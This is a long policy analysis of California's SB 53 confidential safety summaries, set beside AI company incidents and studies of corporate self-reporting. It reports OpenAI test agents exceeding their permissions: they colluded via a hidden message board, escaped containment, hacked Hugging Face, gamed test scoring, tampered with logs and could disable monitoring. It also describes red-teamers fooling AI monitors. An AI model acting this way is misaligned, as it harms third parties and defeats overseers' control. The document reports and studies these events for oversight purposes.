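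If Anthropic had told Cal OES in July that there had been three incidents, the statement would have been false, and anyone with the missing transcript could have proved it. Anthropic would still have had a good claim to the good-faith exception, since it had searched for incidents and did not know about the fourth. The state could reply that the search was too hasty to support an unqualified count, because Anthropic has said it relied on an AI agent's search partly to disclose quickly. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by saying that its search had found three incidents.

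Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, after a request from METR led it to look at the records again. A question from Cal OES about how a company had arrived at a number might also lead that company to recheck its records.

### Earlier reviews and other companies

In Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, and acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

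In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, so comparing a public report with private evidence does not always turn up a serious omission.

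The next review was more critical. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR criticized Anthropic's survey evidence and relied partly on nonpublic information. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original.

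There is less to compare at other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies gave METR access to internal models and private evidence. They could decide which private evidence METR published but had no editorial control. The report is METR's own assessment of the risk, so it does not show whether each company's public statements were accurate.

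METR has also tested monitoring systems directly. METR (2026) described in its June progress report how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. Bot Mutiny reported that, in a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR had not verified this.

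These tests show that even a precise sentence such as "All internal agent sessions were monitored this quarter" could be true of a monitoring system that a skilled attacker could switch off. An insider who knew about the vulnerability would have important information for the state, but that information would not contradict the sentence.

Government institutes have also tested models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reported unsanctioned behavior by Claude Mythos 5 during its own tests. Such tests can reveal a danger without showing whether the company described it accurately.

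### Inadequate, understated or false

The table sorts the main discrepancies between Anthropic's statements and the evidence behind them. The last column gives a prediction of how SB 53's false-statement rule would apply to each statement if it appeared in an internal-use summary.

| Anthropic's statement | What the internal evidence showed | Kind of disagreement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
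| Risk from automated research is very low (February 2026) | METR agreed, but found the support inadequate | Strength of evidence | Company |
| Misalignment risk is low (August 2026) | METR agreed, but mainly because capabilities were limited | Strength of evidence | Company |
| Its public account of monitoring (August 2026) | Withheld examples suggested weaker monitoring | Omission | Open; depends on the wording |
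| AI has not yet doubled research speed (August 2026) | The private estimate was just below two and might have been too low | Understatement | Probably company |
| Three cybersecurity incidents (July 2026) | There was a fourth | Fact | Company, if the search was reasonable |

A company can reach the right conclusion on thin evidence, so reviewers can call the evidence "inadequate" without showing that the conclusion is false. The company's statement might still be misleading if it implied that the company had done more work than it had. But the state would struggle to call a low risk rating unreasonable when expert reviewers had read the internal report and reached the same rating. It would have a much better case if the company had written that it had ruled out misalignment.

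An understatement comes closer to a violation. In a dispute over "not yet by a factor of 2", the state could use the private report to show that Anthropic knew the true figure might be higher and left that out. Anthropic could point out that the same report recorded its belief that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. That is strong evidence of good faith, and Anthropic would probably win. If the private estimate had been 2.5, the report would have been strong evidence that Anthropic did not believe what it published.

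In all three reviews where METR criticized a section of a risk report, it still agreed with the company that the risk was low or very low. It objected mostly to the company's reasoning and omissions. If insiders' reports are similar, they will more often weaken the case a summary makes than prove the summary false. But this evidence comes from a handful of disagreements at one company, and METR was looking for weak arguments, whereas many insiders will come forward because they saw something specific go wrong.

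### Who agrees to a review

METR depends on companies for access. During the November assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment but used free credits for running Anthropic's models, and that METR said its willingness to criticize redactions could affect future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

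Companies that accept these terms may also be more candid than others. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. It does not name xAI, whose current framework contains very little about internal use. A company that expected a reviewer to find false statements would have good reason not to invite one, so false statements may be more common than METR's reviews suggest.

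An insider has more chances to contradict a longer filing. A 186-page report contains hundreds of sentences that a reviewer can test. In a one-page summary, Anthropic could have left out the speed of its research and its monitoring problems.

Reviewers also see mostly what a company has written down and chosen to share. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report, so they could not have discovered a monitoring outage that its writers had left out or never heard about, though an engineer who was there when monitoring stopped could have.

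## What California has done so far when company statements were challenged

California can subpoena documents and sue, while METR can examine a company's evidence only with the company's consent. The main test of the state's powers so far concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Four months later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public.

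### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet without permission and broke into other companies' systems, largely to find answers to the test. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, without many of the safeguards in its public products.

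The agents left their first unauthorized message on May 12 and reached the internet on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage on July 4, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The agents began attacking Hugging Face around July 10. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed its involvement the next day.

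OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. If OpenAI had told Cal OES in early July that its test environments were secure, its good-faith defense might have depended on whether the summary's author had spoken to those leaders or to the team that saw the board in use.

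OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts to review. OpenAI set the period they would investigate as July 7 to 13, which excluded most of the warning signs.

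The researchers reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But Redwood Research said that they did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and that checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. An official therefore can't learn from their investigation whether OpenAI's account of May and June was complete, but an employee who worked on the tests in those months might be able to say.

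### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack

State officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. All but one kind of critical safety incident require actual harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, for example, that loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there is no sign that anyone died or was injured, and the immediate consequences were limited.

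The exception is harder to rule out. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires that a model deceptively subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a blog post that the agents worked for days to trick the test's scoring system and tried to tamper with logs.

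OpenAI could argue that the agents were deceiving a scoring program rather than the company, and that cheating on a test doesn't show a greater risk of mass casualties. The law also exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The state could reply that OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking skill, not deception, but state officials evidently did not take that view.

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold as saying the bar for reporting is so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the version the Legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

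The summaries have a lower threshold in one respect, because they cover assessments of risk even when no harm has occurred. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face was of this kind but too small to meet the definition. If OpenAI assessed whether similar agents could cause a catastrophe, for instance by attacking a power grid, it had to send Cal OES a summary of that assessment, even though it did not have to report the Hugging Face attack.

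### What the summaries could have disclosed

The table places these events in the default three-month filing periods, assuming that they follow the calendar. OpenAI may have chosen a different schedule.

| Period in 2026 | What happened | What a summary could have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | Agents reached the internet without permission; staff saw warning signs and let the evaluation continue | The unauthorized access, and which evaluations OpenAI was not monitoring |
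| July to September | The agents attacked Hugging Face; OpenAI discovered and disclosed its role, then published its report | Which safeguards failed, and whether OpenAI now rated the risk higher |
| October to December | OpenAI reported that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring; California sued | Whether that discovery undermined earlier claims about monitoring |

No company, official or news outlet appears to have described what OpenAI's summaries said, or even confirmed that it filed any.

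The April-to-June summary would have been the most useful, because a company that filed promptly could have sent it to Cal OES days before the attack. But the law only requires companies to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. An employee who notices agents leaving each other messages has not made such an assessment, and on-call staff who decide to let a test continue probably haven't either. OpenAI could have left out both events and still filed a complete and accurate summary.

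Before the attack, OpenAI was monitoring its models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in a "significant majority" of internal coding-agent use, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. A summary could easily have mentioned only the monitored work. That would have been true, but an official could have taken it to mean that internal testing was monitored too. The omission would probably have been material, because OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

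An anonymous OpenAI employee described this gap a month before the company did. On July 24, Booth quoted the employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee also said that the company carefully monitored agents on its coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that was not monitored by default. OpenAI's August report confirmed that the monitors were not running on the evaluations in question.

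If OpenAI had told Cal OES that it monitored all its internal agents, the employee's account would have contradicted the summary, and the company's own report would have supported the employee's account. If OpenAI had claimed to monitor only a "significant majority" of coding agents, both accounts could have been true. The employee also took a risk by speaking to a journalist, since SB 53's whistleblower protections do not mention the press.

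### What Cal OES told the Assembly

On August 10, two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, testified that the office "can receive" quarterly summaries from large developers, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said the summaries would help the state identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. An official who read them for that purpose would look for weaknesses that companies share, and might not ask whether any one company's account was true.

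Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. Without saying yes or no, he replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

It is not entirely clear which threshold Snow meant. In response, Bauer-Kahan listed the law's tests for computing power and spending as well as those for deaths and damage. If Snow meant that OpenAI was not a large frontier developer, the company would not have to send the state any summaries. He more likely meant that the attack was not serious enough to count as a critical safety incident. Pho later reported the state's position that way, and LawAI had named OpenAI in January as the one company publicly known to meet the definition of a large frontier developer. Earlier in the hearing, though, Bauer-Kahan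 had said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Since then, he said, the state's cybersecurity center had briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and was setting up standard procedures for responding to reports. The law had been in force for more than seven months. Bauer-Kahan thought the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful to the state than what it would get under SB 53.

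The companies' representatives chose words that would be hard to contradict. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that the company had reviewed its test logs and "found three cases" of unauthorized access. That was still an accurate description of the search after Anthropic discovered a fourth case. John Lindsay of OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to three unusual conditions that "came together". Evidence of other escapes would not contradict him, because he was explaining only this one.

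### The Attorney General's complaint

By early September Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI, according to a Politico story cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He already had some leverage over the company because he had cleared its corporate restructuring a year earlier under a binding agreement. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

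California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The nuisance claim could succeed even if every statement OpenAI made was true, because it concerns what the company did.

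In the complaint's introduction, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it had robust monitoring, that its test environments were secure enough to stop models from escaping and doing real damage, and that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company actually broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

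Some of these assurances are easier to disprove than others. "Robust" monitoring is close to puffery, and OpenAI could point to the monitoring it did have. A promise that a test environment can contain a model is more definite, and the agents' escape is strong evidence against it. A claim of "constant oversight" would be checkable, and OpenAI's admission that its monitors did not cover these evaluations would largely contradict it. But the introduction paraphrases these assurances, and their exact wording could matter a great deal.

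The California Attorney General and OpenAI also disagree about how the company discovered the attack. The Attorney General writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that its own security alert led it to the agents on July 19 and that it then notified Hugging Face. Emails and alert records could show which version is right. A summary that described how the company found out would give an insider a similarly clear claim to confirm or contradict.

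In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction doesn't define "lost control" or say when the episodes happened, so the figure may include minor escapes as well as serious ones. If OpenAI had told Cal OES that such incidents were isolated, the figure could be strong evidence against the company. The figure would not contradict a summary that gave no count and made no claim about how common the incidents were.

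Bonta also complains that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says it responded to his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, even subpoenas did not quickly get the state the internal records it would need to test a summary.

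The complaint also quotes insiders to support Bonta's argument that the danger is serious. It says current and former OpenAI employees see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. This is a judgment about the future, and it doesn't show that monitoring was off on a particular day or that OpenAI knew an assurance was false.

Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53 or the internal-use summaries. An SB 53 theory is still possible, because the "unlawful" practices banned by the Unfair Competition Law can include violations of other statutes. But Bonta had good reasons to put other laws first. He wants court orders, and SB 53 provides only for a penalty. He can also challenge public assurances under the Unfair Competition Law without proving a link to catastrophic risk, overcoming the good-faith exception, or revealing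 a confidential filing.

According to Boone, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the extent of its violations unknown. Detailed summaries might have provided some of the missing information. The summaries may have contained little about these incidents, Bonta's office may not have obtained them from Cal OES, or his lawyers may have read them and chosen not to reveal their contents.

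OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General. Bonta repeated his accusations in his November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

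### A promise with two possible meanings

The Midas Project's February 2026 accusation tests SB 53 more directly, because it concerns whether OpenAI followed its own framework. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity capability "high". The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

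According to Fortune, OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

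An engineer who reported that the safeguards were missing would have added little, because the argument was mainly about what OpenAI had promised. But an insider could have helped by showing how staff understood the promise before the release. The company's later explanation would look like an excuse if internal guidance had required the safeguards for every model with a high rating, but it would be much more convincing if the guidance had always mentioned autonomy as well.

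The same evidence would matter if OpenAI had written in a summary that it followed its framework. Staff emails that supported OpenAI's reading of the framework would help it defend that statement under the good-faith exception. The exception would not protect it from the separate penalty for breaking the framework, though a court would first have to decide what the framework required. An ambiguous promise therefore gives a company some protection both when it is accused of breaking the promise and when it is accused of falsely reporting that it kept it.

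### Alabama's request for names

Other states have looked for insiders' evidence more directly. On August 4, a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes press reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests and that an agent left notes on how to escape the company's controls. It also cites four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices.

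Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) quotes a Reuters report in demanding all materials about the agent's notes. A tip to a journalist can therefore lead to a legal demand for the documents that would confirm it.

The subpoena also requires OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of model testing, and to hand over the related documents. The request has no start date and is not limited to the Hugging Face incident. For each person, OpenAI must provide contact details, including a phone number, email address and home or business address.

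The subpoena could produce much better evidence than waiting for someone to call a hotline. Investigators could find several witnesses to the same problem, and dated complaints could show what the company knew before it made a statement. The subpoena also orders OpenAI to preserve relevant documents, while SB 53 does not generally require it to keep the records behind a summary.

The employees cannot choose whether to take part. Someone who raised a routine concern with a manager could get a call from an investigator in another state. To comply, OpenAI would also have to list its internal critics, which could make retaliation easier. It might try to work out who had used an anonymous channel, and some employees might stop putting their concerns in writing.

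California's whistleblower laws would protect many, but not all, of these people. A covered employee who warned a manager about a serious danger would have a good claim under SB 53, while someone who complained about a minor flaw in a test might not. A safer subpoena would ask for the complaints with the names removed and let investigators request a name only when they needed to speak to that person.

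### Which statements enforcers use

Bonta challenged broad public assurances about safeguards, the kind of statement that an insider would have trouble contradicting in a summary. He could do so because he had a lot of other evidence, much of it from OpenAI. Besides the admission about losses of control, he cited the company's October report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise.

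OpenAI's own disclosures became evidence against it, so a company's lawyers might conclude that candor is dangerous. They would also have to consider that Bonta cited OpenAI's secrecy to argue that it was misleading the public. A vague confidential summary is less risky, because it attracts no public criticism and Cal OES has no duty to question it.

The lawsuit is still at an early stage, and its allegations are unproven. A judge might treat some of OpenAI's assurances as puffery, or let the nuisance claim proceed without deciding whether the company misled anyone. Either result would be of little use in assessing a false-statement case under SB 53. The attack also had an outside victim and drew worldwide publicity, whereas the state might never learn of a monitoring outage that harmed nobody unless an insider reported it.

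If the case continues, Bonta's lawyers could demand OpenAI's summaries, along with the assessments and drafts behind them. OpenAI would probably ask the court to seal them. The judge and the lawyers could compare what the company told Cal OES with what its employees knew, even if the public never saw the result.

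## What studies of mandatory self-reporting in other fields found

Other mandatory reports are much easier to study than the secret Cal OES summaries. Companies have filed risk disclosures, slavery statements and pollution audits for years, and researchers have measured how specific or accurate many of them were.

The studies are more useful for what they suggest about why reports become vague or false, since some of the same causes exist in California. Their figures are not forecasts for SB 53, because the reporting systems differ. Hundreds or thousands of companies file most of the types of report studied, and investors, campaigners and journalists can read many of them. Under SB 53, only a few companies owe Cal OES a summary, which the public can't read and investors can't sue over, and the Legislature didn't prescribe what it must contain.

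### How specific companies are about risk

Since 2005, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to describe their most significant risks in a "risk factors" section of the annual report. Companies have much freedom in how they write it, and critics have long dismissed these sections as boilerplate. An SEC official once told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that its warning about the economy's effect on its pension assets was "too broad and generic".

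Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, devised a measure of how specific a risk-factor section is. Their software counted the names of people, places and organizations in each section, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores high, while "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" scores low. Accounting students also rated a random sample of the sections by hand, and their 94 ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores.

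The researchers applied the measure to 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. On average, about five words in every 100 were specific. Even a precise sentence consists mostly of ordinary words, so this doesn't mean the other 95 were boilerplate. More tellingly, the risk sections were less specific than the rest of the same reports. They also grew longer over the period without becoming proportionally more specific.

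This measure would be a poor guide to whether an insider could contradict the Cal OES summaries. The sentence "All internal agent sessions were monitored" would score zero because it contains no names or numbers, but an engineer with the right logs could disprove it. A paragraph full of dates and office locations would score highly, though it might contain nothing an insider could contradict.

Researchers can also look for repetition across filings. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (2026), a study of Japanese companies, treats a sentence as formulaic if it contains an eight-word sequence found in at least 30 percent of that year's filings. With only five filers, any eight-word sequence shared by two companies would pass that threshold, so the test would reveal little about the summaries.

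The Japanese study also scores how closely each filing matches the company's previous one, because companies often just revise last year's text. Cal OES could make that comparison even if only one company filed. If a company's July summary repeated its April description of monitoring word for word, and an engineer reported that monitoring had failed in May, the repetition would suggest that nobody had checked whether the old text was still true. That could weaken the company's good-faith defense.

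Companies' disclosures about AI also tend to be generic. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of UK annual reports, cites an analysis of more than 30,000 US filings. Mentions of AI risk had risen steeply in those filings, but companies still described their responses only in general terms. The study found a similar pattern in the UK reports. Most of these companies presumably use AI rather than develop frontier models, so they may have had less to describe than a company with its own safety team.

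### Whether readers learn more from specific reports

Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more in the three days around the filing of an annual report when its risk section was more specific. They did not find this relationship for 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required these sections, so a lasting trait of the companies is less likely to explain it.

They also looked at forecasts by Morgan Stanley analysts, who give each share a best-case, a central and a worst-case value. A wide gap between the best and worst cases means that the analyst considers the share risky. In a sample of 627 observations, the gap reliably predicted how far the actual price would end up from the central forecast, but only for companies whose risk sections were among the most specific fifth. It was not reliable for the least specific fifth.

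Experiments with investors had similar results. Miao, Wang and colleagues, in *Fruitless effort?*, found that generic descriptions of how a company manages risk had a negligible influence on nonprofessional investors. In the experiments in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, specific detail made people more willing to invest when the company described the causes of a risk, but did not have the same effect when it described the consequences.

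An official at Cal OES would probably also learn more from a specific summary, though share prices would not reflect this. But these studies concern how informative a disclosure is, not whether it is true. Hope and colleagues assumed that companies could withhold details but not give false ones, and an insider's report matters most when that assumption is wrong.

### Why vague reports persist

Companies keep writing vague reports despite the SEC's objections, which is odd if specific ones are more useful. The SEC was still trying to discourage generic risk factors 15 years after it introduced the requirement. The law firm Goodwin (2020) described amendments that required companies to move any generic risk factors to the end of the section, under a separate heading.

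Competition is part of the explanation. Hope and colleagues found that companies with high research spending relative to their assets wrote less specific risk sections, presumably because they had more to lose if competitors learned the details. AI developers also have valuable research to protect, but this concern should matter less for the summaries they send to Cal OES because competitors can't read them.

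Legal risk may matter more. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) tested whether vague wording protects companies in court. A 1995 federal law shields companies from some lawsuits over forecasts if the forecasts come with "meaningful" warnings. Congress had indicated that boilerplate warnings would not be enough. But in 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on the warnings, judges were less likely to find a risk section inadequate if it was longer and less specific.

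The researchers suggest this is because a broad warning covers more of what might go wrong. When judges found warnings inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out an important risk. Some judges also seemed to treat length as a sign of substance.

The same study examined letters in which SEC staff ask companies to improve their filings. About 5 percent of the 33,725 annual filings in the sample received a letter about risk factors. Filings with wording common in their industry were less likely to get one, although lack of specificity was the most frequent complaint in the letters the researchers read. SEC reviewers specialize by industry, so they may come to regard what most companies write as normal.

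A Cal OES official who reads only a few companies' summaries could develop the same habit. The companies can't copy one another's filings, which are secret, but two that use the same law firm might get similar advice and even the same wording.

The court results are harder to apply to SB 53. They cover only investor lawsuits that reached a ruling on the warnings. Risk factors are also warnings, whereas most of what a developer tells Cal OES is likely to be assurances. A vague warning protects a company because almost any bad outcome fits it, while a vague assurance such as "We maintain robust safeguards" does so because few facts contradict it. Lawyers have a reason to prefer general language in both cases, but the study measured only the benefit of vague warnings.

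### When the law prescribes little

The SEC tells companies to be specific, but the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 is closer to SB 53 in this respect. It requires large businesses to publish an annual statement of the steps they have taken to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The law firm Linklaters notes that the Act suggests topics but does not mandate any content. The Act sets no deadline for publication, and according to Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act*, nobody has ever brought an enforcement action over a statement.

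Mandatory self-reporting has produced poor results. The Financial Reporting Council, a UK regulator, reviewed modern slavery reporting by 100 major companies with Lancaster University and the country's anti-slavery commissioner. Personnel Today reported that one in ten companies had no statement, and only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read. Most were fragmented, and many contained boilerplate.

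Two campaigning research groups, Walk Free and WikiRate, found that only 20 percent of UK statements met the minimum reporting requirements, according to Procurement and Supply's *Australia's modern slavery laws are failing, according to new research*. Comparing this figure with the regulator's can't show a trend, because the samples and criteria were different. The figure also doesn't measure vagueness, since a statement could meet every minimum requirement and still contain very little information.

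A decade after the UK's Modern Slavery Act, many companies still treated their statements as a formality, despite practice and scrutiny. Gad and Young (2026), in *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement*, assessed the statements of the UK's largest listed companies as of March 2025. They wrote that most businesses treat the statement as a compliance exercise, getting the board to approve it, posting it online and moving on.

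According to Procurement and Supply, Australia's law has stricter requirements and clearer government guidance than Britain's, and Australian companies do better than British ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the content rules, since the guidance and the companies also differ. Walk Free and WikiRate blamed low compliance in both countries partly on the lack of financial penalties. A release carried by Medianet (2025) described progress among Australia's 100 largest listed companies, whose statements independent researchers rate, but said other companies were still publishing superficial statements or none.

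The British government has proposed making some of the content of modern slavery statements mandatory, through a bill now before Parliament (Freshfields, *UK Government proposes changes to modern slavery transparency regime*, 2026).

Modern slavery statements show that many companies will write very little if the law lets them, even when anyone can read and criticize the result. AI developers face no such public pressure over their summaries, which are secret. But the UK law applies to thousands of businesses, many of which may never have investigated their suppliers, while an AI developer must send Cal OES a summary only if it has already made an assessment. California can also fine a company up to $1 million for a false summary, which gives it a reason to be accurate, though not to be specific.

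### Who exposes corporate fraud

Even if a summary makes a checkable claim, somebody who knows it is false has to come forward. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) identified who had revealed frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed 19 percent, more than industry regulators (16 percent), the media (14 percent), auditors (14 percent) or the SEC (6 percent).

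Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting after several large frauds, people whose job was to find fraud discovered only 35 percent of cases. Their share rose to slightly more than half after the Act. Employees were an important source, but most frauds came to light in other ways.

These percentages cover only reported frauds, because the researchers could not study the rest. If companies committed 100 frauds, 40 came to light, and employees revealed 19 percent of those 40, then employees exposed about eight of the 100. The data would omit the other 60 frauds and any employees who knew about them and kept quiet. The data also omit employees who made a mistaken accusation or who persuaded a manager to fix the problem before it became public.

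The 19 percent therefore doesn't measure how likely an insider's allegation is to be true, how likely the government is to win a case based on it, or how much an employee's evidence adds to a case that somebody else uncovered. For SB 53, these questions may matter more than who speaks first, because the state could learn of a problem from the company or the press and then need an insider to prove that the summary was false.

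In a later version of the paper, covering cases from 1996 to 2004, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found that access to information and monetary rewards both significantly affected whether people became whistleblowers. Reputation generally had a weak effect, except for journalists working on large cases. In the 2007 version, they found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government had helped detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits.

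An engineer who runs a company's monitoring system has access to information, but SB 53 offers no financial reward for reporting a false summary. The engineer may also never see the summary, whereas an employee who suspects accounting fraud can read the company's published accounts.

Secrecy also keeps other people who expose fraud, such as journalists and investors, from noticing discrepancies in the summaries. Insiders might therefore reveal a larger share of the false summaries that come to light, even if fewer come to light overall.

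### Rechecking pollution reports in Gujarat

One way to avoid this selection problem is to recheck reports whether or not anyone has complained about them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in a two-year experiment in the industrial state of Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's industrial plants have had to send the state regulator an annual pollution audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and completes a standardized report. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

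But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors had a reason to please the plants. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) per audit, often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed system and left the rest under the usual rules. To check accuracy, staff from independent engineering colleges visited plants in both groups without warning and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

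| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks that counted for the auditor | None in the experiment | A random 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit in the second year |
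| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29 percent | About 5 percent |

The false reports tended to place plants just below the pollution limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors under the usual system reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but rechecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent in the rechecks. They may have thought a result slightly under the limit would attract less attention than an unusually clean one.

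The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms. The plants also polluted less, especially those that had been polluting most.

The reform was tested as a single package, so the researchers could not use the experiment to separate the effect of random assignment from that of better pay or rechecks. Some false reporting continued. The reform did not significantly change how many plants filed an audit, and each year roughly a quarter to a third of them filed none.

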